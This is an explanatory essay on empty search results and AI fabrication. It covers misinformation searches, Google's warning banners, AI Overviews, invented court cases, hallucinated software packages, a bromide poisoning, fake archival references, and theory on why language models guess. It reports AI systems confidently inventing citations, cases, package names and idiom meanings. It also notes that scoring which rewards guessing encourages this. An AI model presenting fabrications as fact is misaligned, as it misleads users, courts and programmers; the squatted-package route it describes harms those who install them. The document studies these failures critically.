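Teachers, librarians and officials often advise people to look up a doubtful claim. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in five experiments with Americans, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sources, usually within two or three days of publication, and sent them at the same time to participants and six professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' most common verdict decided whether an article counted as true, or as false or misleading.

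In the first experiment, a random half of the participants were encouraged to search online before judging the articles. They were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to rate false articles as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the next three experiments, each person judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The last experiment again used separate groups and required one of them to use Google.

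| Experiment | People who judged false articles | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | 1,748 | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | 1,010 | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. The same articles 3 to 6 months later | 982 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19, same people before and after | 386 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
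| 5. New articles, separate groups, Google required | 1,072 | +10.7 | +15 |

In the third experiment, searching still raised belief in the false articles by about as much, even though fact-checks had had months to appear. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

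The last column of the table shows that searching also raised belief in true articles, and by more than in false ones in the two experiments with separate groups. Searching therefore made people readier to believe whatever they were checking, rather than simply worse at telling true from false. On average, a search gave them no warning that an article was false.

To find out why, Aslett and colleagues had participants in the fifth experiment install a browser extension that recorded their first ten Google results. The team measured reliability using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searchers believed the false articles more often than the control group did when at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable sites, but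 searching made no difference when every link came from a highly rated site.

That comparison cannot prove that the bad results caused the false beliefs, as Aslett and colleagues acknowledge, because people's choice of words partly determined which results they got. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% of other queries. Some of that gap exists because a search for a headline will find the article itself, but with the original article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

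One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among participants who checked it, 63% of queries that used "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable publications wrote about famine but not about an engineered one, so adding that word was enough to lead the searcher into a data void.

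Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* reports two criticisms from outside researchers. Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that participants did not choose whether to search, so they may not have behaved as they normally would. Joel Breakstone of Stanford noted that the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed, and that searching raised belief more for the articles they disagreed about. Some participants may have been reacting to a confusing story rather than to bad search results. The second, third and fourth experiments also had no group that judged an article twice without searching, so being asked a second time may itself have prompted some people to change their answers. The first and fifth experiments do not have this flaw, and their results were in the same direction.

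### Google's three messages

In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines in those years never indicated that there was too little information on a subject. Their designers had built them to return "something, anything".

Google began to change this in April 2020. In *Getting to great matches in Google Search*, Tucker (2020), a director of product management at Google, announced a message that American users would see when Google found no particularly good matches for a query: "It looks like there aren't many great matches for your search." A stronger version replaced "many" with "any". The results still appeared below the message, sometimes with suggestions for other searches. Tucker acknowledged that the information might not be on the web at all and suggested checking back later.

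In 2021 Google added a second message, for breaking news, telling searchers that the results were "changing quickly". In August 2022 it added a third, for searches where its systems lacked confidence in the overall quality of the results. This message read "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" and came with tips on checking sources and trying other search terms.

The 2020 and 2022 messages differ by little more than the words "matches" and "results", but they cover different failures. The 2020 message, which covers low-relevance results, comes close to "I found nothing" and would not help against a fraudster's page written to match the query. A searcher in a data void needs the 2022 message, which covers low-quality results. Google worded it cautiously and explained that it did not mean that any particular result was bad or that no helpful information was available.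 Neither message means that the thing searched for does not exist.

### Snippets for questions with false premises

The 2022 announcement also covered featured snippets, Google's answer boxes. For the query "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", Google had displayed a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, without correcting the false premise that Snoopy killed him. Google trained its systems to recognise false-premise questions and reported showing 40% fewer snippets for them.

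That leaves 60% of them, and Google did not publish how many there had been. Where the box disappeared, the only signal to searchers was its absence, which was easy to miss.

An experiment with 96 people in Britain suggests that removing a misleading featured snippet is still worthwhile. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) asked each participant four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Participants answered, rated the credibility of every result on a mock search page, and then answered again. One page had ten ordinary results, and the others had a snippet above nine ordinary results.

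Participants rated the snippets' credibility at an average of 7.8 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary result in the same position. The share who answered correctly fell from 62.5% to 32.3% after they saw a snippet with a wrong answer, and rose from 60.4% to 75% after they saw a correct one. People became more confident in their answers in every condition, including after seeing a wrong snippet.

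The paper's significance tests appear to count each person's answer ten times, once for every result they rated, which makes small changes look more certain than they are. When each of the 96 answers is counted once, the effect of a wrong snippet is still far beyond chance. The evidence for the effect of a correct snippet is weaker (p ≈ 0.03), and there is none for a small decline on the page without a snippet. The snippets probably also had more influence than they would in ordinary use, because participants could not click through to the websites and Bink and colleagues had chosen questions that most people were unsure about.

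### How often the messages appeared

Google's announcements did not give figures for how often searchers would see the messages. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) measured this from outside the company in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. To find queries that might lead into data voids, they collected social media posts from 2006 to 2023 that linked to a page of search results, in effect telling readers what to look up. They ran the resulting 1.4 million different queries on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and saved the first page of results each time.

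About 1% of the queries produced a message, or banner, and in every wave about 98% or more of these were low-relevance banners. Long queries were the most likely to get one. The low-relevance banner is therefore a rather poor sign that something does not exist, because a long, specific query can fail to match pages about something real. The breaking-news notice appeared for two queries in each of the first two waves and for ten in the third. These low numbers are unsurprising because many of the queries were years old.

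Low-quality banners were rare from the start and then vanished. The table compares them with two estimates of how many pages deserved one.

| | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with a low-quality banner | 0.021% | 0.015% | none |
| Pages whose sites averaged 0.5 or less for quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |
| Pages that the researchers' model classed as low-quality voids | 1.16% | 0.44% | 0.72% |

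The model in the last row is a neural network that Robertson and colleagues trained on Google's banners to predict which combinations of queries and websites would receive one. They counted a page as a low-quality void if the model predicted a banner with at least 90% confidence. By that count, low-quality voids outnumbered banners 58 to 1 in October 2023 and 29 to 1 in March 2024. The simpler measure, based on existing quality ratings for about 11,500 websites, gave a ratio of roughly 40 to 1 in the first wave.

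Google plainly left many bad pages without a warning, but the multiples are less certain than they look. Two people checked the model by reading its 20 most confident predictions, whereas 1.16% of the queries is about 16,000 pages. The share that the model flagged also fell by more than half between October and March, although the average quality of the results hardly changed. Google's judgement also differed considerably from the website ratings. In October, only 17.9% of the pages with a low-quality banner scored 0.5 or less.

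The banners also appeared inconsistently. In June 2024 the researchers took the 301 queries that had received a low-quality banner the previous October and repeated them 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. Forty queries produced the banner every time, 166 never did, 90 did only some of the time, and five returned no results. The query "mrna prions", which led to anti-vaccine articles, produced a banner in 56 of the 73 rounds. The researchers looked for a rule based on which pages appeared and how high they ranked, but found none that explained every case. Searchers could therefore conclude very little from the absence of a banner.

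Anyone could avoid the banner by adding "site:" and a web address to a query, which restricts the results to one website. No query with this or any similar operator ever produced a low-quality banner. One of the shared links led to a search for "covid vaccine detox" restricted to Natural News, a site with a quality rating of zero. Someone who followed that link would see a normal Google page on which every result came from that site. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Google's cautious wording may explain the missing banners, since a warning about "some" of the results would be an accusation against a particular site when they all come from it.

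*The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (Williams, 2025) reports that searches on computers in several American states in August 2024 returned no low-quality banners. The measurements do not support the explanation that Google had improved its results so much that the banners were no longer necessary. Average website quality across all the queries rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 between the first wave and the last. For queries that had received a banner in both earlier waves, it fell from 0.627 in March to 0.619 in September, when the banner was gone.

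Robertson and colleagues write that Google may have discontinued the banner or become extremely reluctant to show it. Google announced no change. In April 2026 its help page *Reliable results on Search* still said that users might see the message, but the page may have been out of date.

### Whether warnings help searchers

Few experiments have tested warnings in search results, and their findings are mixed. Robertson and colleagues cite studies by Ludolph and colleagues in 2016 and Epstein and colleagues in 2017 as evidence that warnings generally help people evaluate biased or low-quality results. Both studies predate Google's messages, so neither tested Google's wording or the effect of a banner that appears and disappears from one hour to the next.

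Williams-Ceci and colleagues found in 2024 that warning people that a source's reputation was unknown may have slightly reduced their trust in accurate sources. Google's low-quality banner could have a similar effect, because it applies to the whole results page and does not identify the unreliable results. Someone looking for a company's support number might see the banner above both a fraudster's page and the company's own statement that it has no telephone line, and doubt both.

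## Invented answers about things that do not exist, 2022 to 2025

Google's banners at least sat above a list of links that a searcher could inspect. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several companies launched search products that put a written answer above the list or in place of it. Memon and West (2024) wrote in *Search engines post-ChatGPT* that a traditional search engine would typically return "no match found" when it had nothing relevant, whereas a language model is more likely to guess. They searched two of the new products, Perplexity and Arc Search, for "Jevin's theory of social echoes". No such theory exists (Jevin is West's first name). Both returned confident explanations with fake citations.

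Testing one made-up phrase on two products shows that this happens, but not how often. Memon and West also gave traditional search engines a little too much credit, since by then they rarely returned zero results. Google would more likely have listed some pages about echo chambers and others about West. But anyone who scanned that list could have noticed that none of the pages mentioned the theory.

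AI search could still give false answers when it found real documents first. In November 2023 Memon and West typed the unfinished phrase "problems with abort" into Google's experimental AI search. The answer claimed that infections were four times as common after an abortion, and cited an article in *The Texas Tribune*. This reversed the article's comparison, which was that among women whose waters broke early, infections were four times as common in those who continued their pregnancies as in those who ended them. A search for "problems with aborting pregnancy" produced no written answer.

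### Eating rocks and licking badgers

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and within a couple of weeks people were sharing the strangest ones. One answered "How many rocks should I eat?" Google explained that practically nobody had searched for this before and that few pages took the question seriously, which made it a data void. But a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview linked to it.

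An ordinary results page might well have put the same article at the top, but the searcher would have seen its headline next to the name of a software company and would probably have realized it was a joke. The overview repeated the article's content without the headline or the company's name.

Google said that its overviews generally do not "hallucinate", because it built them to show only information that top search results support. That defence fits the rocks answer, which had a source but still gave the searcher bad advice. Google also reported more than a dozen changes. Its systems would get better at detecting nonsensical queries and show no overview for them, and would rely less on satire and on forum posts that might mislead. When Google leaves out an overview, the only signal to the searcher is its absence, which is easy to miss.

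Google also said that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars. It reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure does not measure how often overviews were false, because an answer can be wrong without violating the policy.

In April 2025 people found that they could type an invented saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation from its AI Overview. The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice", which the overview explained as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) tested other made-up phrases and found that the results page showed both a notice that there were no results for the exact wording and an overview explaining the phrase as if it were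 well known.

Google replied that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available. It said an overview sometimes appears "in an effort to provide helpful context", and that it had already taken steps to keep overviews out of data voids.

An attempted answer can be useful to a person who finds an odd expression in a poem or a relative's letter and may want to know what it could mean, whether or not anybody has used it before. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* called the badger explanation "a logical attempt", and attributed the failure to the assumption that the phrase was an established one. The overview did not separate the claim that people use this saying, which needs a source, from the claim that its words suggest a certain meaning, which does not. Google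 could have written that it found no record of the phrase, but that it might mean you can't fool someone twice, which would have given the searcher both the warning and a possible meaning. This works for sayings because a guess at a meaning is still useful when labelled as a guess, whereas a labelled guess at a telephone number would not be.

### Court cases that never took place

Lawyers can check a case much more easily than most people can check an idiom, because courts number their cases, publishers print the decisions in numbered volumes, and databases index both. Still, in 2023 two New York lawyers representing a passenger in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One was a supposed decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, involving a party named Varghese.

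The volume and page number given for that decision led to the middle of a different case, and the docket number belonged to yet another. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis, the main commercial legal databases, had the decision. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, asked the Eleventh Circuit's clerk, who confirmed that there had been no case in that court with a party of that name since its present electronic filing system began in 2010. This is about as good as evidence that a case does not exist can be, because it came from the office that keeps the records and specified the period covered.

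At the hearing, according to Inner City Press, Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, admitted that he had been unable to find the case. He said he "thought there were cases that could not be found on Google". ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* adds that his firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and the service it did use gave it limited access to federal cases. Schwartz also believed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

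Schwartz's explanation was reasonable for a single case, because Google's coverage of court decisions is incomplete. But Google had none of the six cases. If it missed half of all real decisions, independently of one another, the chance of it missing six real ones would be 1 in 64. When Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases either, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT and, in his words, "continued to be duped". In his sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Castel accepted that using a reliable AI tool is not improper, but found that the lawyers "abandoned their responsibilities" when they submitted the invented opinions.

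Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. A few involve the people who decide cases. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that do not exist.

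Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses false citations that nobody looked up. He considers the total small, "all things considered". The number of cases has been falling in 2026: 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models.

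Some of that decline may disappear as late additions to the database raise the counts for the most recent quarters. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) found only 712 in the database at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since.

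Specialised research tools have not removed the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include answers that misdescribed real cases, so the rate of wholly invented answers was lower.

Even an ordinary web search can now return a made-up legal precedent. In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in London, and that the reference was understood to come from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

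The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million known citations and flags those with no match, giving the user a plain empty result. Hicks acknowledges that the service cannot check whether a real case supports the point for which a lawyer cites it.

Searches for the most notorious fabrications, which once returned nothing, now return warnings. A search for Varghese leads to Castel's opinion and to news reports that the case is fictitious.

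### Software packages

Most programs rely on packages of ready-made code, which programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a language model recommends a package that does not exist, the installation normally fails with a message that the registry has no such package. This is a literal empty result, and it protects the programmer because no unknown code runs.

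Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models' code relies on packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models thousands of programming tasks and collected 576,000 samples of code. Some tasks came from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. To identify the packages each sample needed, they searched the output for installation commands and asked the model to list them, once after showing it its own code and once after repeating the original task. They then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

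The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. These nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. These rates do not measure how often a programmer would encounter a bad installation command, because such commands appeared in only about 7% of the output and most of the names came from the follow-up questions.

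The rates also do not measure what a model does when no suitable package exists. Half of the tasks came from descriptions of real packages, and most popular Stack Overflow questions have working answers. The models were therefore inventing packages mainly when a real one would have worked.

To test whether the invented names were random errors, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never returned in 39%. Three of the four models they tested for this could also distinguish real package names from invented ones more than 75% of the time when asked directly. So a model may recommend a package and then, when asked, correctly identify it as invented.

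Repetition matters because a failed lookup protects the programmer only until someone registers the name. Anyone can publish a package under an unused name, and if an attacker has done so, the lookup succeeds and the programmer installs the attacker's package. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call the belief that a registry check prevents this "the illusion of verification". The programmer needs to know that the package is legitimate, but the check shows only that it exists. The Instamart customer had the same problem with the telephone number.

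The security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, as Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. This suggests that people install such packages, although some of the downloads probably came from automated systems that copy or scan everything on a registry.

Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. That is close to the earlier rate for commercial models, and the one open-weight model was in the same range, at 4.8%. The earlier and newer rates are only loosely comparable, because Churilov took names from the code itself. Spracklen and colleagues had rejected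 that method because the name in a program can differ from the name of the package. An earlier version of Churilov's paper had overstated the rates, partly because of this mismatch, and the correction lowered them by about a fifth.

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names had appeared on the registries about six months later. One of these carried malware, and others may have been registered by researchers or people reserving a name. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages the registries had previously removed for malware. npm had blocked 13 of these names with placeholders. A placeholder works like a warning in search results, and it protects users better than an empty slot because nobody else can take the name.

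### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a case in which a chatbot may have left out a warning about a real substance. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had been replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, and the upper limit of normal is 7.3. He grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

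Before the experiment, the man had read about the harms of salt and was surprised to find literature only on reducing sodium, and none on eliminating chloride. This was a kind of informative empty result, since doctors have no reason to recommend a diet without chloride. He took the gap as a reason to try such a diet himself. He then consulted ChatGPT, where by his account he read that bromide can replace chloride.

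Eichenberger and colleagues had no record of the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody can say what reply he received. They inferred from the dates alone that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they suspect that the reply concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable, but it doesn't show that he got the same answer, and the question as they report it did not mention food.

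A search for the health effects of sodium bromide would have turned up warnings. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and Eichenberger and colleagues cite estimates that it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (2023), an earlier case report, lists psychiatric disturbances, tremors, an unsteady gait and rashes among its effects. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (2025), a European review, collects cases in children and adults. The man might not have heeded these warnings, given how he interpreted the missing literature on chloride. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

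### Imaginary books and records

Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, dates the first requests for invented books to the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model in late 2022, according to 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*. The requests increased in the summer of 2025, after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI and had not checked. Ten of the 15 books on the list were invented but attributed to real authors. Readers who asked for them had seen them recommended in a newspaper and may not have known that AI was involved.

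A published book is fairly easy to rule out. Kristan looks for it in WorldCat, a joint catalogue of thousands of libraries, and if a recent novel by a famous author isn't there, it almost certainly doesn't exist. Letters, diaries and official files are harder, because there may be only one copy, in a box that nobody has catalogued in detail. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" (*AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*). Her library estimates that ChatGPT generated about 15% of its emailed reference questions, though only some of those contain invented references.

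In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians use heavily, published a notice about invented references to its holdings. Chatbots had made up catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even entire platforms. The ICRC's *Important notice* warns that these systems "cannot indicate that no information exists" because their purpose is to generate content. This is overstated, since chatbots sometimes do say that no information exists, but researchers cannot count on them to do so. A search for an invented reference in the ICRC's own online catalogue would find nothing.

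Some archives now offer their own AI assistants, which can cause the opposite mistake. Finn and Khosrowi point out in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* that these assistants can search only the documents that an archive has digitised. The European Parliament's archive invites users to "chat directly" with its documents, and they may suppose that they are searching everything. If the assistant finds nothing, they may conclude that the whole archive has nothing relevant, although the assistant searched only the digitised part.

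### When people stop believing the catalogue

The Red Cross also states in its notice that if a reference cannot be found, "this does not mean that the ICRC is ..." which an archive would once have had little reason to write. The reference may be incomplete, the document may be in another institution, or an AI system may have invented the reference.

Other institutions describe the same suspicion. According to Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*, Falls's remarks suggest that people do not believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist. The article also quotes a local-history site whose users start with a chatbot and then wonder why they can't find anything to corroborate its answer. A survey by the Library Freedom Project, summarised in Slashdot's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, found that library users increasingly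 trust chatbots over librarians and become defensive when they learn that a title is fictional. These reports show that the distrust exists but not how widespread it is, because they come from library staff, who never hear from people who searched the catalogue, found nothing and gave up.

An empty search result may not persuade someone who is already confident that a record exists. In the earlier example, a good search that found nothing left an undecided person 95% sure that the thing did not exist. After the same result, someone who had been 99% sure that it existed, because a chatbot had given them a catalogue number, would put the chance that it does not exist at only about 17%. They would then need another explanation for the missing record, such as a faulty catalogue, a careless librarian or concealment. Archives do sometimes withhold documents, so concealment is not an absurd explanation.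 But the person was wrong to be 99% sure in the first place, because a catalogue number is weak evidence that a record exists when it comes from a system that produces such numbers for real and imaginary records alike.

Schwartz made a similar mistake about Google, but people who have not used a chatbot can make it too. Retraction Watch describes a psychologist at a hospital in Sheffield who asked the librarian for works listed in a published paper and was disappointed that they could not be found. The references were fake, but the journal's name had made them seem credible. Fake references also predate AI. By 2017, at least 400 papers had cited "The art of writing a scientific article", a nonexistent work whose details were filler text.

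Libraries have limited time to prove that things do not exist. Falls told Vergano that her library will ask researchers to check their sources and disclose when a reference came from AI, and will probably have to limit the time its staff spend on verification. A shorter search misses more of the records that do exist, so when the library reports that it found nothing, that will be weaker evidence than before that the record does not exist.

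## Why language models guess, research from 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT could have answered Steven Schwartz, "I don't know of any decision involving a party named Varghese." A language model's design allows that answer, but asking for it is not always enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

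### "Nothing exists" as one sentence among many

To choose the next token, a language model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax makes every probability positive and the probabilities add up to 1, so no set of scores produces an empty list. Softmax also keeps only the differences between scores, so the probabilities do not change if all the scores fall by the same amount. A search engine that ranks documents can at least check whether its best score is low.

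In practice, a language model has to use words to tell a user that what they asked for doesn't exist. It could return a blank reply by starting with the token that marks the end of a reply, but its training text contains few blank replies, and most people would take one for a fault.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

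P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks for Instamart's support number, and the model gives a probability of 40% to one fixed sentence denying that there is a number and 60% to replies that open with "The number is". If that 60% is spread evenly over the ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, each has a probability of only 0.6 in ten billion, so the denial is by far the most probable complete reply. But the reply is generated from the first word onward, and the choice in the first few words is between the denial and all the possible numbers combined. Software that always takes the likelier opening will therefore print a number every time, and software that picks at random according to the probabilities will print one 60% of the time.

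A language model is unlikely to retract the opening of a statement that has already been written. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of a prompt that begins to list the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami". No true continuation exists, but the model is unlikely to write a retraction such as "never mind, I have no idea" because ordinary text rarely contains one.

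This explains why a generator has no automatic empty result, but not why it writes falsehoods. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be written as next-token probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce language one word at a time. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would also write token by token, but it would never state a falsehood. Part of the explanation for the 60% in the example lies in the training data.

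### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then use it to generate text. A phone's predictive text works well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". If the same software wrote whole sentences about who ate what, where and on which day, nearly all of them would be false, even though people do write sentences of that kind. Kalai and Vempala worked out how many falsehoods should result when a predictor is used to generate text.

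Their argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. They call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

The argument also uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the observations in a large sample are of things seen exactly once, about 20% of future observations will be of things not in the sample. About 20% of a calibrated model's statements must therefore be absent from its training data. The model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

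With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F / H − 7 / √n

where n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them divided by n, F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. Take a million documents, with M at 0.2 and a million falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its statements. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum falls to 4.3%.

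The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, so it excludes arithmetic. It assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training data contain no errors, that the world does not change, and that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the rest. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these conditions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, which strengthens a result about minimum error rates. The theorem also requires calibration, which developers can give up. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before the training that made it a chatbot, and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

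Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not explain why chatbots invented references, which are among their best-known fabrications. Authors, libraries and publishers all list the same books and articles, so few real titles should appear only once in the training data, and the theorem then sets no minimum rate for invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title reliably, in which case a database built from the same training data would do better.

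Another limitation is that the framework, in its simplest form, counts a statement as true if and only if the source of the training documents could produce it. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, concludes that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. This definition resembles the closed-world assumption that Reiter described for databases. It suits birthdays better than phone numbers that do not exist, because "Instamart has no support number" would count as a hallucination if nobody had written it down, even if it were true. Kalai and Vempala note that they could define truth separately without changing the result, but the result would still not cover what a model should do when someone asks for something that does not exist.

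### Judging is easier than generating

The 2025 paper extends the argument to other kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with a task that looks easier, deciding whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from valid text and half come at random from the set of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then

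generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often real text contains them.

The proof treats the two ways of misjudging a statement separately. If the model accepts a falsehood, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error. If the model rejects valid statements, it gives them too little probability. A calibrated model must assign all but a small remainder of the missing probability to falsehoods below the threshold.

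For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the judging error is 50%. The formula then gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also the error rate of random guessing.

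Training tends to keep δ small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions. If the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would be such an improvement.

Kalai and colleagues also extend the result about facts seen once to question answering, where "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model with only predictive training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections to this bound are larger than in the earlier theorem. They lower it from 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples, and to about 8% with a million. The paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above the bound, so no general argument of this kind could raise the bound much.

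Errors of judgement have other causes too, and these also lead to errors in generated text. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process tokens rather than letters. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, so a model might give a fraudster's telephone number without guessing.

The theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that every question has one correct answer, even though it also allows the response "I don't know." This assumption holds for a question about Kalai's birthday. But Instamart has no support number, and the theorem doesn't include a separate response for telling a person who asks for it that no such number exists.

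### Why scoring rewards a guess

Chatbots often have some information about their own reliability, so ignorance alone cannot explain why they guess. For example, some of the models Spracklen and colleagues tested could usually recognise invented package names when asked. Developers also train models further after the predictive stage, partly to reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this training.

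Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that abstains when uncertain.

Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and state the rule in the question. The expected score of a guess becomes

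p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

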